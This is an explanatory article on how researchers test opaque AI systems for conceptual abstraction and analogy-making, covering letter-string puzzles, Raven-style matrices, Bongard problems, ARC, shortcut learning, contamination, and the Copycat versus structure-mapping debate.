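# Testing AI systems for conceptual abstraction and analogy-making when only their behaviour can be seen

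## What are abstraction and analogy-making, and what makes a system opaque?

Abstraction is the ability to find what different cases have in common, ignore what does not matter, and apply the result to a new case. Analogy-making is the closely related ability to see how the parts of one situation correspond to the parts of another, even when the two look nothing alike. Psychologists have tested people on puzzles that require both since at least the 1930s. Computer scientists wanted machines to have both abilities from the beginning. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed forming "abstractions and concepts" among its aims. The strongest AI systems are now large neural networks, and nobody can tell how such a network reaches an answer by inspecting its parts. Testers therefore have to judge whether it has a concept mostly from its answers.

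### Concepts, abstraction and analogy

In these tests, a concept is a category or relation that applies to many cases that look different. For example, "inside" covers a coin in a purse and a dot in a circle, and "successor" covers b after a and Tuesday after Monday.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main options: a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. On the ability view, to have the concept CAT might be to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Most cognitive scientists prefer the representation view. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a version of it in *Concepts* (2024), but notes that researchers who study animals often ask the more modest question of whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category. The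 disagreement matters for testing because enough varied behaviour comes close to settling whether a system has a concept if concepts are abilities, but is only evidence for one if concepts are something inside the system.

Much later work on analogy builds on an account by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*. Gentner separates attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). To understand the statement that an atom is like the solar system, a person pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet, drops the attributes, and carries the relations across:

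REVOLVES-AROUND (planet, sun) → REVOLVES-AROUND (electron, nucleus)

People who compare the atom to the solar system don't infer that the nucleus is yellow, and they leave out some relations too. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by a principle of systematicity, which holds that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution constrain one another (if the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it), but temperature is not part of that system.

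The distinction also separates analogy from similar kinds of comparison. A distant star system with a yellow sun and circling planets shares both attributes and relations with ours, which Gentner calls literal similarity. A sunflower shares only its looks with the sun. In the statement "the hydrogen atom is a central force system", the source of the comparison is already general. It consists of a central object, a lighter object and an attraction between them, without details such as colour to discard. Gentner calls this kind of comparison an abstraction. Analogy can also produce abstractions. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) writes that comparing two cases makes their common structure stand out, and that a person may then keep that structure as a general schema for later use.

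The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives analogy a far larger role. No instance of a category exactly matches an earlier one, so in his view even recognising a familiar thing involves an inexact match, or analogy. The slogan "a concept is a package of analogies" summarises this view. One of his examples is "shadow". People speak of the rain shadow of a mountain range and of a young swimmer in the shadow of a mother who swam at the Olympics, and they could as easily call the green patch under a tree after a snowfall a snow shadow. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*, a statement by Hofstadter's research group, places recognising an apple on a table and recognising a mess in a friend's romance on a single continuum.

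Gentner and Hofstadter also disagree about which part of analogy-making is hard. Structure-mapping starts from existing descriptions of the two situations. Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter, objects in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that finding the right description is much of the work. Her example is Joe Biden calling himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. "Bridge" could be described here as an object, an attribute or a relation, and a relation could connect different numbers of things. A program that matches descriptions by their form will miss the likeness to the Golden Gate Bridge unless someone has written both descriptions in the same form. Mitchell thinks the description and the mapping should develop together; the builders of the structure-mapping program have published counterarguments. Both sides still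 agree that an analogy maps one situation, the source, onto another, the target, and preserves relations rather than surface features, which is enough agreement for building tests.

### Four kinds of test item

Much of the research uses small artificial puzzles, because a researcher can state in full what knowledge they require. Four formats recur.

Hofstadter devised the letter-string analogy, in which the solver constructs an answer instead of picking one from a list. Hofstadter and Gabora (1989) work through the standard example in *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition*: if abc changes to abd, how can one change ijk "the same way"? Most people see the change as replacing the rightmost letter by its successor, and answer ijl. A more literal rule, "replace the rightmost letter by d", gives ijd. The most literal of the three, "replace the whole string by abd", gives abd, which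 virtually nobody offers. All three rules fit the example and differ only in how abstractly they describe it. Replacing ijk with iijjkk makes the item harder. Mitchell and Hofstadter point out in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* that a rigid use of the successor rule changes only the last letter and gives iijjkl. A solver who sees three pairs in place of the three letters will change the last pair together and answer iijjll.

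Raven's Progressive Matrices, by contrast, are multiple choice. John Raven designed them in the 1930s as a non-verbal intelligence test. Each item is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing, and eight candidates to fill the gap. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, analyse an easy item. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, one with dark lines, one with striped lines and one with clear lines. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and oblique in the bottom row. The bottom row already has a diamond and a triangle, so the missing figure must be a square. Its lines must be dark, because the row already has striped and clear ones, and oblique, like the others in the row. Only one candidate meets all these conditions. Some of the others meet only some of them, so a person who has worked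 out the shapes but not the lines could choose the wrong square.

Researchers turn the figures into numbers for systems that accept only text. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) includes a matrix with three numbers in place of each figure. Each number gives the value of one attribute, such as size or colour. The top left entry, for example, is (3,5,5). The first numbers are 3, 6 and 4 in the top row, and 4, 3 and 6 in the middle row. The bottom row has 6 and 4, so its missing first number is 3. The second and third numbers stay constant along each row, and in the bottom row they are 1 and 7, so the missing entry is (3,1,7).

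A Bongard problem shows six frames on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state the concept that distinguishes the two sets. Mikhail Bongard, a Russian computer scientist, published a hundred of these problems in a book on pattern recognition. In one, the figures on the left are large and those on the right are small; in another, the contrast is between three and four. The frames within a set also differ in other ways, which the solver must ignore. In Bongard's original version, the solver constructs a sentence as the answer. In the other three formats, the solver applies a rule and can answer correctly without stating it.

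The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of a thousand grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC task begins with a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver is then given a new input grid and must construct its output, with the right colour in every cell. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) includes a task of this kind based on the concept of sameness. A grey line divides each input grid into two halves. The output contains both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they differ. The solver isn't given the word "same" or any other hint.

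All of these formats give the solver the material to compare. Everyday analogy often also requires remembering a useful earlier case, which people do unreliably. In one study that Gentner describes, participants had to write a persuasive analogy for a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. A high score on letter strings or grids is therefore no evidence about how well a person or machine does this kind of recall.

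### Networks that nobody can read, and programs that anyone can

A neural network is a program made up of simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts them over many examples until the network produces the desired outputs. A language model is a large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, which enables it to produce text. A reasoning model is a language model with further training that leads it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

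Reasoning models produce much longer outputs than ordinary language models. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, gave both kinds of model number versions of Raven's matrices and counted the output in tokens, the words and word fragments that these models read and write. The ordinary models, GPT-4 and Llama 3, averaged 21 tokens. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, averaged roughly 4,500 to 19,400, depending on the model and the setting. Newer models have since replaced all four.

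These systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can tell how they reach an answer by examining their parts. This is true even when the parts are public. The developers of Llama 3 published its weights, but these are billions of numbers, none of them labelled with a concept such as "successor". What the network has learned is spread across the weights, and it processes a problem through a long series of arithmetic operations. Mitchell lists the difficulty of telling what a network has learned, and how it applies that to a new problem, as one of the approach's two main drawbacks, along with its need for large amounts of training data. The steps that a reasoning model writes out are also output from the same network, so researchers need separate evidence that they match the underlying computation.

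Older symbolic programs, by contrast, can be inspected. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program from the 1980s based on Gentner's theory, takes as input two sets of logical statements, for instance about the solar system and the atom. It pairs their elements by explicit rules, such as "If two relations have the same name, then pair them". It then assembles the pairs into consistent overall mappings and ranks these by score, with extra credit for connected systems of relations. If it pairs the sun with the nucleus, anyone can look up the rule and the score behind that choice. Some programs for ARC are just as open. The winner of a 2020 competition searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations for a sequence that turned every demonstration input into its output, and that sequence is the program's rule for the task.

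For a program to be readable, people must supply its knowledge by hand. Even then, being able to read it does not show that it has the concepts its symbols name. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, Mitchell said that structure-mapping programs had no internal model of what "revolves around" meant. The phrase was only a symbol, which had meaning only for the human reader. Inspecting a program can still establish which rule it followed.

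### Scores

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of items a system gets right, and it depends on several choices by the designers. Blind guessing scores 12.5% on an eight-option matrix but almost nothing on an ARC grid. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed three attempts at each test input and counted it as solved if any one was correct. Designers also have to decide which answers count as correct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, for a well-known set of letter-string problems, the researchers relied on their own intuitions about which answer displays abstract reasoning.

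An average score can also hide a system's weakness on one kind of rule. In the version of the matrices with the widest range of numbers, Camposampiero and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 76.6% of the items but predicted the right value only 8.4% of the time for attributes that followed an addition or subtraction rule. DeepSeek R1 solved only slightly more items (82.8%) but predicted the right value for these attributes 65.8% of the time.

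A finer breakdown of this kind shows where a system succeeds but not how. Suppose a language model is told that abc changes to abd, is asked to change ijk in the same way, and answers ijl. It may have applied the concept of a successor, or the problem may have been in its training text, since the example has been in print since the 1980s. A tester could find out how the Structure-Mapping Engine reached an answer by reading its program, but with the language model the tester has only the answer.

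## Why do correct answers not show that a system has a concept?

A correct answer eliminates only the rules that would have given a different answer. In the letter-string problem, at least four rules turn abc into abd, and they give different answers for some targets but the same answer for others.

| Rule | Answer for ijk | Answer for ijkl |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter by its successor | ijl | ijkm |
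| Replace the last letter by d | ijd | ijkd |
| Replace every c by d | ijk | ijkl |
| Replace the third letter by its successor | ijl | ijll |

Barring a slip, a model that answers ijl is not replacing the last letter with d, or every c with d. But it may well be changing the third letter rather than the last, because in ijk they are the same letter. This is true of every three-letter target, so a tester could try all 17,576 without finding out which of these two rules the model follows. The single target ijkl would be enough, since each of the four rules gives a different answer for it.

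How much this matters depends on the concept being tested. Both rules that give ijl use "successor", so a tester interested only in that concept may not mind which rule the model follows. But the answer gives almost no evidence about whether the model has the concept "last".

### How much one item can show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts a size on this. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model changes the last letter or the third. After each answer:

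new odds = old odds × (probability of that answer from a last-letter model ÷ probability of that answer from a third-letter model)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose also that models sometimes slip, so that either kind gets ijk right with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the odds don't change, even after a hundred such items. On ijkl, a last-letter model is right with probability 0.9, but a third-letter model is right only by a lucky slip, say with probability 0.05. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the last-letter rule by 18 (0.9 ÷ 0.05). A tester who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be about 95% sure of the last-letter rule. A wrong answer would instead have multiplied the odds in favour of the third-letter rule by 9.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.1).

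Many items fall in between. If the two kinds of model pass an item with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is 1.125, and it takes 25 passes in a row to match the evidence from one pass on ijkl. The length of a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it can provide about whether a system has a concept.

The calculation also compares only the rules that the tester has thought of. A fifth rule is to replace whichever letter comes latest in the alphabet with its successor. This turns abc into abd, ijk into ijl and ijkl into ijkm, so a model that follows it passes every item so far, and the 18 to 1 figure is not evidence against it. To detect this rule, the tester needs a string that runs backwards through the alphabet, such as lkji, which the last-letter rule turns into lkjj and the latest-letter rule turns into mkji.

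### Shortcuts

Researchers call a way of getting test answers right without the ability the test is meant to measure a "shortcut". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore sort the pictures correctly in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, so it had learned to sort by position.

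Machine-learning researchers usually test a network on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training examples. This checks that the network has not merely stored its training examples. But any coincidence in the training examples is likely to appear in the test examples too, so a network can pass by using either the intended rule or the shortcut, and the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however large the test set is. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on material that differs systematically from the training examples, as the moved stars did.

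Such coincidences also occur in data that was not designed as a demonstration. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with good accuracy but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

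### The RAVEN answer sets

A well-documented shortcut in tests of abstraction involves RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. They generated the puzzles by computer because neural networks need far more examples than the sixty items in a standard Raven's test. They used 42,000 puzzles for training and 14,000 for testing. The best network in the original study scored 60%, and college students scored about 84%. Other groups soon built networks that scored higher than the students.

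Hu and colleagues then trained a network on the eight candidate answers alone, without the matrix. This left no pattern to complete, so a solver that relied on the intended reasoning could only guess. Mitchell reports that the network scored about 90%, against 12.5% for guessing.

The explanation is that the program made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer at random. Suppose the right answer is a large black pentagon, and that two of the wrong answers differ from it in shape, two in size and three in shading. Then six of the eight candidates are pentagons, six are large and five are black. A solver that picks the most common shape, size and shading will choose the large black pentagon without seeing the puzzle. Wrong answers in a multiple-choice test should be similar to the right one, because otherwise a solver can reject them too easily. But in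 RAVEN they all differed from it by a single attribute, so a solver could identify the right answer as the candidate most similar to the others.

In 2021, Hu and colleagues published a repaired version of RAVEN, I-RAVEN (Impartial-RAVEN), which generates the wrong answers in a more complex way so that a majority vote would no longer pick out the right one. Some networks that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on I-RAVEN. Others have since scored well above 84% on I-RAVEN or a similar repair, according to *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022). Mitchell doubts that the repaired puzzles are free of subtler biases.

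The answers-only experiment shows that a network could get a very high score without reasoning about the matrix, but not that every high-scoring network did so. Odouard and Mitchell examined two networks that could not have taken the majority vote, because they scored each candidate without comparing it with the others. These networks got 73% and 89% on RAVEN puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell then wrote 290 new puzzles by hand around two concepts that RAVEN already used, sameness and progression. The networks' scores fell to 49% and 62% on sameness, and to 44% and 68% on progression. Both networks could solve a matrix in which the colour stayed the same along each row, but failed on one in which the inner figure in each square had the same shape as the outer figure. Ruling out the known shortcut was therefore not enough to show that the networks had a general concept of sameness.

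### Control experiments, from a horse to chest X-rays

Hu and colleagues' experiment uses an old method, in which the experimenter removes something the ability would need and checks whether the answers stay right. Psychologists often teach this method through Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to read, count and do sums, and answered by tapping a hoof. Sceptics first suspected the owner of signalling, but Hans could still answer when the owner was away. That check could not show whether Hans was counting or watching people, because the new questioners also knew the answers.

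In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports testing whether the horse Hans could answer questions when nobody present knew the answer. When Hans had to read a number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. For sums, two people each whispered one number to him, so neither knew the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when they knew it. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue, a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when Hans's taps reached the right number.

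Researchers now run the same kind of control on AI models that take both images and text, by asking questions about an image without showing it. In *MMGist* (2026), models that received only the text answered up to 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images and videos from six widely used benchmarks, and four leading models of the time kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on the text of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the leading models, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average.

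The wording of such a control affects its result. When Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was markedly less accurate than when they asked the question as though the image were there. A tester who used only the guessing version would underestimate how well the model can answer from the text alone.

Benchmarks can pass this control. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with and without the images and videos. The model scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without, and it got only four tasks right on all three attempts without them. It therefore probably doesn't get most of its score from the wording of the questions. The control doesn't test for shortcuts in the images themselves, such as a telltale background.

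### Contamination

A system can also give the right answer because its training data included the test problem or a close copy of it. This is called contamination. Mitchell thinks it happens rather often, according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. The essay also describes what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which the training data lacks the exact question but contains enough similar questions and answers for the model to piece together a reply. A model trained on many worked letter-string problems might answer a new one correctly in this way, with no general concept of a successor.

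A model that remembers the answer ijl is as likely to give it as a model that works it out, so the likelihood ratio is again 1 and the item no longer helps to tell them apart. Contamination isn't evidence that the model lacks the concept either, because a model (or a person) can have seen a puzzle before and still be able to solve it without remembering the answer.

To guard against leaked questions, testers can keep some tasks unpublished, as Chollet did with 200 of the thousand ARC tasks, or use a model that is older than the test. Asadi and colleagues built their text-only X-ray model on a language model released a year before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. They also found that models scored significantly higher when the prompt named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that the models had learned patterns specific to the benchmarks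 from public training sets, and perhaps some leaked test questions too.

Keeping test items secret prevents a system from recalling exact answers, but approximate retrieval is harder to rule out. If the secret items closely resemble published ones, the system may still answer correctly by drawing on similar questions in its training data. Testers can make the items less familiar, but unfamiliar items may be harder for reasons unrelated to the concept, and failures then become difficult to interpret.

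### Wrong answers can mislead too

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the general ability or knowledge a test is meant to measure, from performance, which is what someone does on the test. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction.

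Infants' everyday behaviour can hide what they know. They drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. This test, which didn't depend on hand control, revealed that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

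Removing an obstacle does not always uncover an ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that the failure to speak probably did reflect a missing competence.

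Machines face obstacles of their own, such as having to choose from a fixed list of labels. Some image-recognition networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. For example, one pattern of light and dark bars is labelled "crossword puzzle", which is less strange given that the network cannot answer "some vertical bars". Zhou and Firestone showed people the same kind of pattern and made them choose from the network's labels. People picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

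The letter-string arithmetic shows why such obstacles make failure weak evidence. Suppose the tester presents ijkl as a blurred image, and a last-letter model gets it right only half the time because it often misreads the letters. A third-letter model still gets it right with probability 0.05. A correct answer is still informative, favouring the last-letter rule by 10 to 1. But a wrong answer favours the third-letter rule by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.5), compared with 9.5 to 1 in the clean version of the item. Reading the letters is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides the ability being tested.

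Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC. Accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the intended concepts when the grids were presented as text, where unintended rules accompanied some correct answers. It understated the same models' grasp when the grids were presented as images.

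Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about crediting machines with abilities they lack or overlooking abilities they have. Geirhos and colleagues propose a version of Morgan's Canon, a rule of caution from animal psychology, under which researchers should never credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its behaviour. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) objects that such caution is one-sided in practice. Psychologists who study people discount both successes and failures, but researchers who study language models almost always discount only successes, which the paper considers a bias against minds unlike our own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that comparisons can also be uneven because human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

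The two positions conflict less than they seem to. It is sensible to follow Morgan's Canon and start by assuming a shortcut when a shortcut would explain the successes so far just as well as the ability would. But the Canon doesn't justify treating a failure as proof that the ability is missing when a system with the ability would often have failed too.

### Is there more to a concept than correct behaviour?

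Someone might object that hidden rules don't matter, because if concepts are abilities, a system that handles successors correctly has the concept "successor", whatever goes on inside it. We already accept that a child knows the alphabet without inspecting the child's brain.

The usual reply accepts the definition but points out that a test samples only a small part of the behaviour. An ability covers everything the system would do, including on items that nobody has set. Odouard and Mitchell quote the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who describes a concept as "a competence or disposition for generating infinite conceptualizations of a category". Even the small domain of letter strings contains nearly twelve million strings of five letters. If the task is to change the last letter, a model that always changes the third is right about every three-letter string and wrong about every longer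 one. It lacks the concept of "last" even by the objector's standard, but would get full marks on a test made up of three-letter strings. Geirhos and colleagues similarly remark that a lookup table could reproduce the labels in a dataset as well as a network could. The table would have no answer for an example outside the dataset.

This reply does not refute the ability view, because someone who holds it can treat the ijkl example as advice about choosing test items. Both they and people who think concepts are inner representations need items on which the rival rules give different answers.

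### What opacity adds

A tester who can see only a system's behaviour can't directly observe which rule it uses. The tester therefore has to think of other rules that could produce the same correct answers, devise items on which those rules and the intended one give different answers, and accept that the list of rules may be incomplete.

Psychologists also see only people's behaviour when they use Raven's matrices, as they have for decades, but they know a good deal about how people solve such puzzles and where they go wrong. People also take the test without first practising on 42,000 similar items, and Mitchell notes that such practice would spoil it as a measure of general intelligence. Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that a machine with humanlike scores must be using a humanlike strategy. A network may rely on a metal token in the corner of a scan, or on fine patterns in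 an image that are almost invisible to the human eye, and a tester who pictures how a person would do the task is unlikely to think of either. Finding the flaw in RAVEN took no special access, since the answer sets were public, yet several groups competed for higher scores on it before Hu and colleagues reported the flaw.

Asking the system to explain its answers does not reliably solve this problem. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions also wrote out its reasoning, including descriptions of the X-rays. Some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations. The researchers knew that the model had not seen the X-rays only because they had not given it any.

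## What do idealised domains control, and what does each leave open?

Researchers do much of their testing in idealised domains, which are small artificial worlds of problems whose designers can state explicitly what a solver needs to know. They do so because nobody could list all the rules that might lie behind a correct answer to a question about everyday life, and a language model could have picked up a good reply about a bridge loan, the bridge of a song or water under the bridge from its training text. A string of four letters allows far fewer possible rules.

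Mitchell recommends idealised domains partly for this explicitness and partly because they help keep people from overrating machines. Words and photographs mean much more to people than to the machines that process them. Someone who reads a fluent answer about "bridging the gender gap" may assume that the machine knows what people know about bridges, for example that nobody can drive across a raised drawbridge. A letter-string answer such as ijl does not encourage that assumption.

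Mitchell also argues from other sciences, which begin by isolating a phenomenon in the simplest form they can. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter (1984) compared the letter-string domain to the ideal gas of physics, a simplified, imaginary gas that helps physicists understand real ones. Mitchell accepts that the simplification may remove whatever makes real analogies hard. Some researchers think machines can develop general abilities only from much richer data or experience.

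### The knowledge a puzzle assumes

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues propose that human thinking is founded on four systems of "core knowledge", which cover objects and how they behave physically; agents and their goals; number, including elementary arithmetic; and the geometry of the surroundings, including relations such as "in front of" and "contains". Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to need only this kind of knowledge, which he takes to be innate, so that people and machines could be compared fairly. A person needs no schooling to see that one shape is inside another, whereas a vocabulary test would favour whoever had read more English.

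The comparison is still uneven because people have core knowledge from early childhood, while a machine has to acquire it. Mitchell would therefore let developers train a system on the core concepts, but not on the puzzles. A machine that fails an ARC task about containment may lack the concept of an object, the ability to abstract, or both.

Letter strings depend on the alphabet, which people have to learn. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) therefore specifies which facts about letters a solver may use: the order of neighbouring letters, the special status of a and z as the two ends, sameness, opposites, positions in a string and small whole numbers. It excludes the shapes and sounds of letters, the words they spell, and arithmetical facts such as that t comes eleven letters after i. The remaining relations stand for others outside the domain. "Successor" is a simplified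 version of any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "neighbour of", and the group abc represents a family or a neighbourhood.

Hofstadter and Mitchell easily enforced these exclusions in Copycat, the program they wrote for the domain, by leaving the other facts out. Nobody can do that with a person or a language model, so solvers may bring knowledge that the problems don't require. People tend to scan strings from left to right, recognise forward alphabetical order more easily than backward order, and know the start of the alphabet better than the middle. Copycat has none of these biases. If people do worse on cba than on abc, the cause may be their experience with the alphabet rather than a weakness in analogy.

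### How Copycat solves a problem

Hofstadter and Mitchell built Copycat to model how people stretch a concept to fit a new situation. In one of their problems, aabc changes to aabd, and the task is to change ijkk in the same way. Most people treat the two k's as one unit and answer ijll rather than ijkl.

Some people also want to account for the double a in aabc. They match aa with kk, which leaves the c at the right end of aabc to match the i at the left end of ijkk. This suggests reading ijkk backwards, from k down to i, and replacing i with its predecessor, h, which gives hjkk. Hofstadter and Mitchell call such a change of concept a slippage. "Letter" slips to "group of letters" in ijll, while "rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor" in hjkk.

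A slippage needs a reason in the problem. If abc changes to abd and the target is ijk, reading the target backwards gives hjk. The problem has no double letters to justify that reading, and Hofstadter and Mitchell call the answer "downright bizarre".

Copycat keeps about 60 permanent concepts in a network called the Slipnet, where slippage between two concepts is more likely the closer they are. Many small pieces of code called codelets, which the program picks partly at random, build a temporary description of the problem in a separate workspace. One codelet might join two neighbouring k's into a group, and another might link that group to the letter c in the other string. When a codelet finds a group, the concept "group" becomes active in the Slipnet and triggers more codelets that look for groups. The distances in the Slipnet also change as the description develops. Copycat therefore works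 out what the strings contain and how they correspond at the same time, and each affects the other.

A number called the temperature measures how well the description fits together. When it fits together poorly, the temperature is high and the program's choices are more random. As the description becomes more coherent, the temperature falls and the program settles on an answer.

Researchers can stop a run at any step and see which letters the program has grouped, which parts of the two strings it has matched and which rule it has proposed. If it answers ijll, they can check whether it treated kk as one unit. Because the choices are partly random, repeated runs give different answers, and researchers can compare each answer's frequency with the program's rating of its quality. Hofstadter wanted obvious answers to be common, far-fetched ones to be rare, and subtle, elegant ones to be rare but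 highly rated.

Mitchell points out that Copycat uses hand-written concepts, learns no new ones, and always receives both situations to compare, so it never has to recall a useful earlier case.

### Who describes the problem?

Copycat also figured in a dispute about what a program must do for itself before its success counts as analogy-making. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised programs that start from hand-written descriptions, including the Structure-Mapping Engine, for skipping the process of making sense of a situation. They argued that this process cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, so they rejected the defence that another module could supply the descriptions. For example, they thought people probably have a single rich description of DNA in long-term memory but use different parts of it for different analogies. Someone who compares DNA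 to a zipper needs to think of its two strands, while someone who compares it to a computer program needs to think of the order of its units.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that two processes can depend on each other and still be separate, as breathing and circulation are. Physiologists have learned a lot by studying each of those separately. They also pointed to Phineas, a program from the late 1980s that used the Structure-Mapping Engine as one component to help build new descriptions. In one example, Phineas had no theory of heat and received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It found a stored case in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, matched pressure with temperature, and proposed a new process that amounted to heat flow. It then used its general knowledge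 of physics to fill gaps in the proposal, made further comparisons where needed, and checked whether the new theory explained the original observation.

Forbus and colleagues argued that Copycat was hand-coded too. Its designers chose which concepts could slip into which, how easily, and how abstract each concept was. It had 26 predicates for relations, while Phineas had 174. Forbus and colleagues illustrate the limitation by asking what Mercury, Venus, Earth should change to if abc changes to abd. The answer is Mercury, Venus, Mars. The Structure-Mapping Engine could find it from separate descriptions of alphabetical order and of the planets' order from the sun, but Copycat could find it only if someone had already entered a link between the two orderings.

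Phineas is good evidence against the claim that building descriptions and comparing them are inseparable. So is Mitchell's own 1993 analysis of Copycat, which, as Forbus and colleagues note, divides the program into parts that do one and parts that do the other. But the reply is weaker against the complaint about hand-coding, because people also wrote the physics vocabulary that Phineas used to describe the brick and the water. Forbus and colleagues concede that some of their descriptions contained little meaning.

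The two sides still disagree. Mitchell repeated the objection in 2021, while Gentner (2025) writes of general agreement that analogical mapping involves structure-mapping. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, note that researchers often use Gentner's theory as a standard.

The dispute matters for tests of current systems because whoever prepares a test item also chooses how to describe it. In a picture version of a Raven's matrix, the solver has to discover that the shape and direction of the lines matter. A number version lists the relevant attributes in the same order every time, so a language model that solves it has found the rule after someone else picked out the attributes. The same caution applies to a program by Lovett and colleagues, which used the Structure-Mapping Engine to solve 56 of the 60 problems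 in the Standard Progressive Matrices. People had already divided the pictures into objects and told the program which attributes and relations to look for.

### Four domains compared

The four main formats assume different knowledge and have different weaknesses.

| Domain | Knowledge assumed | Form of answer | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | Alphabetical order, sameness, position, small numbers | Constructed string | Several answers may be defensible |
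| Raven-style matrices | Shape, size, shading, number, regular change along a row | Usually a choice from eight | The wrong options can give away the right one |
| Bongard problems | Shape, size, number, spatial relations | Constructed sentence | Someone must judge whether the sentence states the right concept |
| ARC | Objects, goals, number, simple geometry | Constructed grid | An unintended rule can produce a correct grid |

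Mitchell recommends including tasks in which the solver constructs an answer, because shortcuts are probably harder to find when there are no options to compare. In RAVEN, for example, a network could pick the correct answers from the options alone. The tester can also learn more from constructed answers. For the target ijkk, the answers ijkl, ijll and hjkk point to three different readings of the problem. A multiple-choice version would separate these readings only if its designer had thought of all three.

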